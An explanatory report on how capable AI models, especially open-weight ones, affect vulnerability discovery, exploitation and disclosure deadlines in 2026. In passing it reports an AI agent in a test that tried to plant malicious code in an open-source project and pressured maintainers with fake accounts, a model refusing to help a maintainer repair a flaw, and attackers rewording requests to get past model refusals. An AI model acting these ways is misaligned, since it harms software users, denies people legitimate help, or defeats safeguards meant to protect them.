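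The secrecy of Windows source code may still have hindered the weaker model, which built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. If so, keeping source code secret protects a program only from models below a certain level of ability. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on programs without public source code. Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow because AI is getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code.

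The eight successful Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. That is cheap for full control of a machine, but exploiting any of the 21 flaws requires an ordinary user's access to the machine, which an outside attacker would first have to gain some other way.

Microsoft's updates still give attackers the repaired program, but the company does not have to publish a fix before the update that contains it. Secrecy therefore removes the period when attackers can read a fix that users cannot yet install, which lasted a median of 19 days for the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test. It does not shorten the time users take to install an update. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update management service, as an example of fairly fast installation. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's machines, and does not force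 them to restart until day 11.

Administrators who cannot install every fix at once use Microsoft's ratings to decide which to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14, and gained full control of a machine through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues note that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do. An administrator who postpones a fix because an exploit would take a person too much work may give a model enough time to build one.

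Slow installation is worst on devices other than ordinary computers. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for every update. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers worry especially about phone operating systems and router software, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. An exploit that a model built in two days could work against such a device for most of that time.

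## Has the spread of capable open models led to the predicted harm?

Since around the end of August 2026, anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that builds working exploits. The disaster that some people predicted has not happened so far. Attackers seem to be exploiting about twice as many flaws as in 2025, and exploiting them sooner, but both trends began before Z.ai published the weights. It is hard to tell how much open-weight models have contributed to either trend, because people who run them privately leave no records with a provider.

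### The predictions

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it said it expected abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) quotes this warning and two stronger ones from the same week. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it would give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all software and lead to chaos.

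In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by saying that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had done far worse than closed models on ExploitBench. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in September made that evidence out of date.

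Some of these predictions would take much less to prove right than others. Brockman predicted an acceleration, and the Five Eyes agencies described one they thought had already begun. Wiblin and Mowshowitz expected something far worse. Anthropic gave no date and said only that the results "could" be severe, so its warning is hard to prove wrong. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with Z.ai.

### Lambert's reply and revision

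In April, Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, called the reaction to Mythos Preview "misguided open-weight fearmongering". In an essay a few weeks before the end of October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. In Lambert's view, there would have been more break-ins, but they would have looked like a faster version of an existing trend. As evidence, Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little had visibly changed in the month or so since its weights came out.

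A rush of serious vulnerabilities and reported break-ins followed. On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discussed with Florian Brand whether they had been wrong about the risk. Five days later Lambert published a partial revision. Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and admitted not being a security expert. Lambert thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make in a hurry, and gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. But Lambert noted that the trouble had so far been limited to people who run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

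A quiet September does not show that releasing GLM-5.3's weights in April would have been harmless, and the revision does not address this weakness in the argument. Glasswing's members had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the weights. If the weights had come out in April, they would have had no head start over attackers. Repairs have been slow, however, so the difference may be modest.

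### What happened in "Black October"

The name "Black October" spread online in the second half of the month. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a popular Reddit thread in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. The thread combined newly disclosed flaws with break-ins, some of which were months old. The table below lists the main events separately, along with a ransomware case that came to light the same month.

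| Event | What happened | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers disclosed two flaws, and attackers soon exploited them | The researchers used AI models; this is no evidence about the attackers' tools |
| GitLab and Node.js | New vulnerabilities became public | None in The Daily Dot's account |
| AOMEI Backupper, a backup program | Attackers tampered with the vendor's update servers from April to July | None in The Daily Dot's account |
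| Affiliates of two ransomware groups | Attackers targeted about 62 organisations | Strong, from the attackers' own logs |
| AI agents that exceeded their instructions | Models took actions that nobody had authorised | Certain, because the developers and testers were running the models themselves |

PHP2Shell refers to two flaws, both a decade old, in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that on 21 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. On 26 October, it added them to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

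An earlier case also shows how a defender's discovery can lead to attacks. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. The discovery allowed the vendor to repair a flaw that somebody else might have found and kept secret, but it also led six groups of attackers to it.

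The ransomware case is the best evidence of attackers using AI. Ransomware groups lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, and their partners, called affiliates, carry out the break-ins. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), the security company SOCRadar examined a server that the attackers had left exposed. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI models. A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the models carried out the work. The attackers accessed the models through OpenRouter. The Hacker News calls the models "commercial", a term that could include models with published weights.

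Lake also describes a hacker who used ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing, from late September to early October. Other incidents on Lake's list involved no attacker. In a July test at AISI, for example, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers, who refused. ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now* also mentions incidents during testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Irregular. Testers need better controls to prevent these accidents, and keeping weights secret would not have helped.

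October's events therefore provide good evidence that AI helps people find flaws and some evidence that it helps them attack. The evidence about open-weight models is thin. In the AOMEI case, the attackers were already active in April, two months before Z.ai released even GLM-5.2.

### Twice as many flaws, and about twice as many exploited

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the CVE catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Glasswing accounts for few of them, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries up to 9 November, or about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

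Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. If the number of flaws doubles, a constant share means that attackers exploit twice as many. The counting site CVE.ICU recorded 48,150 vulnerabilities in 2025, and 1.4 percent of that is about 670. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for the year, already twice the 2025 figure. At that pace, the year would end with about 1,570, or 2.3 times the 2025 figure. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 figure is calculated from the percentage, not counted.

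People who maintain computers face more than four newly exploited flaws a day, up from fewer than two. Most are in products that any given hospital doesn't use, but someone still has to check whether the hospital is affected.

The percentage of catalogued flaws that are exploited can mislead. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, does not calculate it for this reason. More organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue has grown partly because it is easier to get a flaw listed. That change does not explain the increase in exploited flaws. If easier listing inflated the total and the percentage still held steady, exploitation grew as fast as the inflated total.

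Google found a smaller increase. It counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 212, two thirds more than the year before. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already known, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and announcements, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox, because this is easier than finding new flaws.

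Attacks are also starting sooner. Cornelißen reports that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers move even faster when someone publishes a proof of concept, an example of how to exploit the flaw. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of the attacks it observed with such examples began within 48 hours of the example's publication.

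AI has made the number of public exploit examples a poor measure of danger. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 examples and analyses by mid-August, 87 percent of its total for 2025. Fake examples written by AI now commonly appear after a prominent disclosure. VulnCheck most often rejects submissions because they contain no exploit code.

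The dates make it unlikely that capable open-weight models caused most of this. Google's eight-month period ended just as GLM-5.3's weights came out. The fall to 80 days covers only the first half of the year, and GLM-5.2 came out only in June. Closed models, weaker open models and attackers' ordinary improvement must explain most of the change up to the summer.

Figures for the rest of the year will be more informative but still hard to interpret. The number of recorded flaws rose sharply in the autumn. CISA put it at over 67,000 in late September. Experts projected 96,000 for the whole year, but VulnCheck's count passed that before mid-November. However, closed models improved over the same months, and a rise in recorded flaws mostly reflects the work of the people who report them.

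Vulnerability counts also do not measure how many break-ins each flaw leads to, which can range from none to thousands. They leave out harm that involves no software flaw, such as when a scam victim loses their savings. Saxe also expected criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

### Why it is hard to trace an attack to a model

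When attackers break into a hospital, investigators may recover the malicious program and a record of the machines the attackers reached. This evidence may not show whether a person, a closed model or a downloaded model wrote the program. A provider's records could show this, but no provider has records when someone runs a downloaded model privately.

Investigators therefore depend heavily on mistakes such as the ransomware affiliates' exposed server, which more careful attackers would not make.

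Even widespread attacks can be missing from official lists. OpenEMR is free health records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. More than 100 vulnerabilities in it became public in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. The first attacks came within 24 hours of the new flaws receiving their CVE numbers, and over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight vulnerabilities. On 4 December, none of the eight was on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and an address does not show which AI model, if any, an attacker used.

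People can also learn of a break-in months after it happens. Attackers were inside AOMEI's update servers from April to July, and people were still discussing the case as news in late October. If someone used GLM-5.3 for a similar attack in September, the victim might not know until 2027.

The public record is strong evidence that the worst predictions have not come true so far, but much weaker evidence that open-weight models have played no part in ordinary crime. If an attacker had used a downloaded model to shut down hospitals across a whole country, almost everyone would have heard about the attack, even if nobody could identify the model, and there has been no such news. But suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that privately run models have contributed to many recent attacks, and that if they had, there would be a 30 percent chance of an investigator having proved it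 in public by now. The absence of proof should lower that person's estimate only to about 41 percent.

### What does an open model add?

The marginal risk of a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Estimating it requires comparing what happens if the developer publishes the weights with what happens if the developer doesn't but attackers still have everything else, including closed models, older open models and stolen passwords.

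Open-weight models would probably have added little risk in the case of the ransomware affiliates, who already had models that did the work. When a model refused, they reworded the request instead of switching models. SOCRadar concluded that reused passwords helped them most. At one victim, a single password opened the servers, the backups and the security systems. A downloaded model would not have made the passwords easier to steal, though it would have made the affiliates harder to catch.

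The added risk also depends on the user's skill. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that the difference would be far smaller for a state that employs hundreds of hacking experts. By the same reasoning, a state would gain relatively little from a new open-weight model because it has its own experts. An amateur would gain the most ability but may struggle to run a large model privately, so an inference provider could still stop them. The greatest added risk may come from criminal groups in between, which can afford the hardware but have had to buy exploits or do without.

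In June at least, many criminals seemed more interested in AI than able to use it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's refusals. But he also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs that researchers had found in real attacks were not very good, and that attackers did not yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale. This may help explain why little changed in the first month after GLM-5.3's release, since criminals may need months to build tools around a new model and teach each other to use them.

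The same release can look harmless or serious depending on which models it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds fairly little for an attacker who already has GLM-5.3, but a great deal compared with the open-weight models of early 2026. A developer deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably compare it with the models attackers already have, but a government deciding what to do about open-weight models as a whole needs the comparison with the earlier ones.

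### What defenders gain

Open-weight models also have a marginal benefit, the protection they add beyond what closed models already provide. Z.ai's tests give some idea of how large this benefit could be. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them around 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high in severity, a milder rating than they received elsewhere.

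Z.ai's discoveries show that defenders can find large numbers of old flaws with a model that no American company controls. Z.ai found the flaws itself, so the discoveries do not prove that the public needed the weights. SC Media also does not say how many of the flaws have been fixed.

Open models matter most to organisations outside the vetted programmes. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that the strongest American models go to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. It adds that open models may be the only realistic basis for AI defence for most countries and companies in the near term. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar case in *When guardrails go wrong*, calling Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in a clear example of how open models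 make defence easier. The investigation does illustrate a benefit, but one success cannot show that defenders gain more than attackers do.

Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than it was helping them exploit them. The true share of AI-discovered vulnerabilities that are exploited is probably higher than 1 percent, because attackers do not announce which flaws they found with AI. In the same month, ekr (2026) judged in *AI security policy* that the situation favoured attackers and might continue to for some time. But ekr also wants trustworthy developers to publish open-weight models, partly because a local model from an untrusted developer might behave maliciously.

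These judgements are easier to reconcile because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that this imbalance could be temporary, since AI may eventually install urgent fixes without interrupting a website.

The benefits also reach people unevenly. *The dual use gap* points out that small organisations, open-source maintainers and local governments may lack the tools and expertise to use defensive AI, even if it improves faster than offensive AI. Open weights solve part of this problem, since the volunteers behind software like OpenEMR could search their code with GLM-5.3 without joining a vetted programme. The clinics that use OpenEMR would still have to install the fixes, and in November they had less than a day to do so before the first attacks.

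## How should vulnerabilities be disclosed when a model can read every fix?

The researcher who found the flaw in Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, gave its maintainers 90 days to fix it before she published the details. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic, which both report large numbers of flaws, decided that 90 days had become too long. Both expect attackers with capable models to find many of the same flaws in that time. Project Zero also assumes that attackers understand a fix as soon as it appears. Shorter deadlines put pressure on the people who write fixes, but do much less for people waiting for a fix to reach them, such as the hospital staff in the example.

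### How the 90-day deadline came about

In the 1990s many researchers published the flaws they found, often on a public mailing list called Bugtraq, because vendors told privately about a flaw tended to leave it unfixed. Publication pushed vendors to act, but it also told attackers about flaws that users could not yet repair. Waiting until the vendor was ready avoided that problem but removed the vendor's reason to hurry. The compromise was to report a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, set up in 2014, chose a 90-day one.

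The threat of publication worked only because Google was willing to carry it out. In 2015, according to Tech Brew, Google disclosed a flaw before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

From 2021, Project Zero followed a rule called "90 + 30", which gave a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then 30 more to get the fix to users (Shepherd, 2026, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). If the vendor finished on day 40, Project Zero published its account of the flaw on day 70. If the flaw was still unfixed on day 90, it normally published then. The extra 30 days made sense as long as few attackers could work out a flaw from its fix, because many users would have updated before the account came out.

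### Project Zero's fixed deadline

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero switched to publishing each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It also abolished the extra 30 days it had allowed for installation, so vendors now have to release a fix early enough for users to install it before the flaw is published. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

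For now, this gives users more time to install updates from vendors that fix flaws quickly. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 10, its users have 80 days to install the update before the details come out, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the vendor takes until day 85, its users have five days.

Silvanovich argues that a flaw being fixed in private is less likely to stay private than it used to be, because several people, some of them malicious, may use AI to find it. Silvanovich also treats the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation as zero, calling this a reasonable but imperfect model of attackers. On that assumption, withholding the written account for another 30 days keeps it from defenders when attackers already know what they need. The delay may also persuade administrators that they can safely wait to install the patch.

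Project Zero also had a practical reason. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old policy, its staff often had to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw counted as fixed and whether a grace period applied. A set date requires no negotiation, and both sides can automate it. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed each flaw, but this will not affect the date.

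Attacks may begin almost as soon as a fix is public. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a fix for a web library publicly for review. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. This may have been partly a coincidence, because automated scanners send common kinds of attack to websites all the time. Madhavapeddy also cites two other products that came under attack 9 and 20 hours after their advisories.

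However, Anthropic's best model failed to exploit the flaws behind more than half of the Firefox fixes it received in June, and GLM-5.3 never succeeded against Chrome. When a model cannot exploit a flaw alone, a detailed account of that flaw could still save an attacker a lot of work. But a vendor cannot know in advance which flaws an attacker's model can exploit, so it is sensible to plan as if it could exploit all of them.

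Project Zero is shortening the period in stages because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that they might have to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by others, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. A gradual change gives them time to prepare, but in 2028 a vendor with too few engineers to fix both a serious flaw and one with a deadline will still have to choose which to fix first.

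### Anthropic's two deadlines

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it wrote its old policy assuming that people would write fixes at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. It says it now sees more flaws found independently more than once, but gives no figures.

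Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it, so Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. But if two flaws are equally easy to find, the more serious one has the higher expected harm, and a maintainer who can fix only one this month should fix that one. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws encourages this.

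Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details after a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a delay between a patch and the full details, now cut from 45 days to 30, so that users can install the patch first. Project Zero considers such a delay meaningless. The delay probably does little against an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 for two days on each fix, but it still hinders people with weaker tools. Its value will shrink as open-weight models improve.

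Anthropic has been slow to enforce its own deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck noted that 168 of Anthropic's findings were about to reach the 90-day limit and called the following month the real test. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws that were past the limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long. Maintainers who expect extensions have less reason to hurry, however short the official deadline is.

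### Two months of secrecy over PHP

OpenAI's approach grew out of PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that attackers exploited in October. The PHP project had known about one of them since a security audit in 2024. The PHP Foundation said the fix was delayed because the possible fixes threatened to break existing programs or create new problems, and the security team was afraid of choosing the wrong one (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). It also said that at the time nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, and that the few developers who understood that part of the code were busy. The Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

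In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the flaw with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team found both flaws independently a few weeks later. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. An attacker with the same knowledge could therefore have found the flaw too.

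OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers led the repair while Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others prepared protections. The participants agreed to an embargo, under which they would keep the flaws secret until Thursday 22 October. It broke down on 20 October. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) recounts that an anonymous post appeared, screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, so PHP released the fixes a day early.

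Someone may have known about the vulnerability even sooner, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. *Speeding Up Patching* (Kelley, 2026) reports other attempts about 12 hours after the leak, none of which managed to run an attacker's code.

The participants then argued about who had broken the agreement. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the Foundation's complaint against Chainguard, an open-source software supplier that shipped the fixes to its customers early. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, did not find those reports convincing. Suppliers have an incentive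 to ship early because doing so protects their own customers while everyone else is still waiting.

Before the PHP fixes were ready, British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and hundreds of websites became unavailable. Even after the release, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

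Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and getting into a network connected with the US government.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation until it broke down at release. The secrecy lasted long enough for the maintainers to finish a fix and for others to prepare protections. A 30-day deadline would have been much worse unless it also produced a faster fix. Even if Calif reported the flaws on the last day of August, the deadline would have passed three weeks before the fixes came, 51 days after the report.

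### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI published a plan based on this experience on the day PHP released the fixes. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan, which is for critical flaws that affect many products at once. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it. Next, they warn selected organisations that need time to prepare. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write a filter that blocks attacks.

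In the third stage, the participants bring in governments, as OpenAI did with CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force in the PHP case. Once the fix and the publication date are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. In the last stage, after the release, the participants publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

The plan sets no deadline. Participants would reconsider the timing if attackers began using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk. To decide whom to tell early, they would consider whom an organisation protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers would have the final say.

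OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long the secrecy should last and how to weigh the benefit of early warnings against the risk of leaks. Its separate policy for ordinary flaws, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers both open-source and commercial software. C# Corner's *OpenAI’s New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities* describes that policy's timelines as open-ended by default.

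| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI's five-stage plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Those its own researchers find and report | Those it finds in open-source software, or in closed software it has permission to test | Critical flaws that affect many products |
| Time from report to publication | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days if serious, 45 if not, or sooner if a patch comes out | No fixed period |
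| If the fix is late | Publishes anyway | May allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress | Participants reconsider the timing |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | Follows a separate Google policy | 7 days, with 7 more possible | Participants reconsider the timing |
| Other exceptions | Details already public, a vendor's request to publish, and rare cases such as the Spectre and Meltdown hardware flaws | Critical infrastructure, changes to technical standards, and AI findings that no person has reviewed | Maintainers decide case by case |

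### Larkspur under the old and new deadlines

In Larkspur's original timetable, the researcher reported the flaw on 5 March, the corrected code became public on 20 April, the release followed on 27 April and the hospital updated on 20 June. The table shows when the details would have become public under each rule if everyone had worked as fast as they did originally.

| Rule | Details come out | Compared with Larkspur's release | Time until the hospital updates |
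|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's old 90 + 30 | 27 May | 30 days after | 24 days |
| Fixed 90 days | 3 June | 37 days after | 17 days |
| Fixed 60 days | 4 May | 7 days after | 47 days |
| Fixed 30 days | 4 April | 23 days before | 77 days |
| Anthropic, serious flaw with a 14-day extension | 18 April | 9 days before | 63 days |

Under Anthropic's policy, the full technical details would normally follow on 27 May, 30 days after the release. The policy does not specify how much the earlier publication would contain if there were still no patch.

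If attackers can read a fix at once, the hospital is in danger from 20 April, when the fix becomes public. It stays in danger for 61 days under the old rule, the fixed 90-day rule and the fixed 60-day rule. The 30-day rule is worse if the maintainers do not speed up, because attackers get the details 16 days before a fix exists.

Now suppose the shorter deadline makes the maintainers finish everything by day 30. The hospital updates on 4 June instead of 20 June, still 61 days after the fix, but an attacker who finds the flaw independently has 16 fewer days to use it. If the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is 0.5 percent each day, the chance that one finds it before the fix falls from about 21 percent over 46 days to about 14 percent over 30. That improvement is worthwhile, but if the maintainers miss the deadline, every attacker can read about an unfixed flaw. A 30-day rule is therefore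 a good idea only if most maintainers can meet it.

Disclosure deadlines do more harm when a fix is very late. Suppose the maintainers need 100 days and release the fix on 13 June. Project Zero would have published the details ten days earlier under the fixed 90-day deadline, and also under the old rule unless it had allowed a grace period. With a 60-day deadline, the details would be public for 40 days before the fix, and with a 30-day deadline, for 70 days. If the hospital again updated 61 days after the fix, the 30-day deadline would leave it running software with a publicly described flaw from 4 April to 13 August.

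The hospital would at least learn about the flaw from publication, and its staff could then block calendar files from outside or separate the scheduling system from patient records. Before publication, only attackers who had found the flaw independently would know about it, and the hospital would have no reason to take precautions. But the small clinic has nobody to read the warning, so early publication would only add to its risk.

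### Getting fixes to users first

Larkspur's maintainers could have protected the hospital better by developing the fix privately and telling the scheduling company about the flaw before the release. They worked in an open repository, so the corrected code was public for a week before the release. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists private patch development as a standard step, along with an embargo list of organisations that hear about a flaw early. If the scheduling company had been on such a list and had shipped its update on the same day as Larkspur's fix, the hospital would have been exposed for the 12 days it took to install the update, instead of 61. None of the new deadlines would shorten the exposure by nearly as much.

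Browser makers can go further because they control the whole route from the code to the user. Google has released weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, and Mozilla now updates Firefox weekly too. If each fix went into the next weekly update, the median wait of 19 days in Anthropic's June test would fall to about three and a half, and no fix would wait more than seven. Three and a half days is still long enough for a model that needs 12 hours to build an exploit, so browser makers also need to keep the code private until the update is ready. Madhavapeddy notes that Google prioritizes getting Chrome's fixes to users over putting them in its public repository. Most volunteers cannot do the same because they don't control the computers that run their software.

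Automatic updates most help people who would never install a fix themselves, but they also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Attackers can also abuse the update system, as they did when they tampered with AOMEI's servers. Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending each update to a small share of machines first, but this gives attackers more time to exploit the machines still waiting for the fix.

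A vendor can sometimes protect users before it has a proper fix, for example by switching off the part of a program that contains the flaw. Silvanovich expects vendors to do this more often and says it makes it even harder to decide whether a flaw counts as fixed. Being unable to import calendar files for two weeks would be a nuisance for the hospital, but probably better than leaving the flaw open.

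### Can volunteers meet a 30-day deadline?

Many open-source maintainers are already overwhelmed. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that PHP has only one full-time employee. In the open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced Akrites, a joint project to help repair the open-source software they depend on. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or about 12 percent. That number of patches is nearly three times VulnCheck's count.

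Anthropic includes a suggested fix with its reports where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. This help should save maintainers time, but writing the code is only part of their job. Madhavapeddy points out that making a security patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than finding a flaw, and that maintainers' capacity to check reports and release fixes has barely grown.

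Vetted access can also hinder the maintainers who have to fix a flaw, as it did in Madhavapeddy's case. Somebody else had found the flaw with Claude Fable, but when Madhavapeddy asked Fable to examine the affected code, it refused on security grounds. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro did examine it and found several related flaws. If a company uses its model to find flaws and sets a deadline for fixing them, it should give the maintainers a version of the model that will help with the repair. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for its verification programme, but applying takes up some of the 30 days.

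Even with a 14-day extension, the Larkspur volunteers would have missed Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws. They would have been two days late if publishing the corrected code were enough, and nine days late if a release were required. A better rule for small projects might set a short deadline and make extensions depend on visible progress, as Anthropic's policy does, but allow more than one extension. Project Zero rejected this kind of negotiation because it reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one. Its fixed deadline suits large vendors with engineers on call much better than it suits volunteers.

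### Slow updates and rushed fixes

Some organisations, such as factories that have to wait for planned maintenance, cannot update within 30 days even when a fix exists. Anthropic will agree a longer timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure, but Project Zero names no such exception. Longer secrecy helps these organisations only until attackers find the flaw themselves or learn about it from a fix, so it is more useful before the fix comes out than after.

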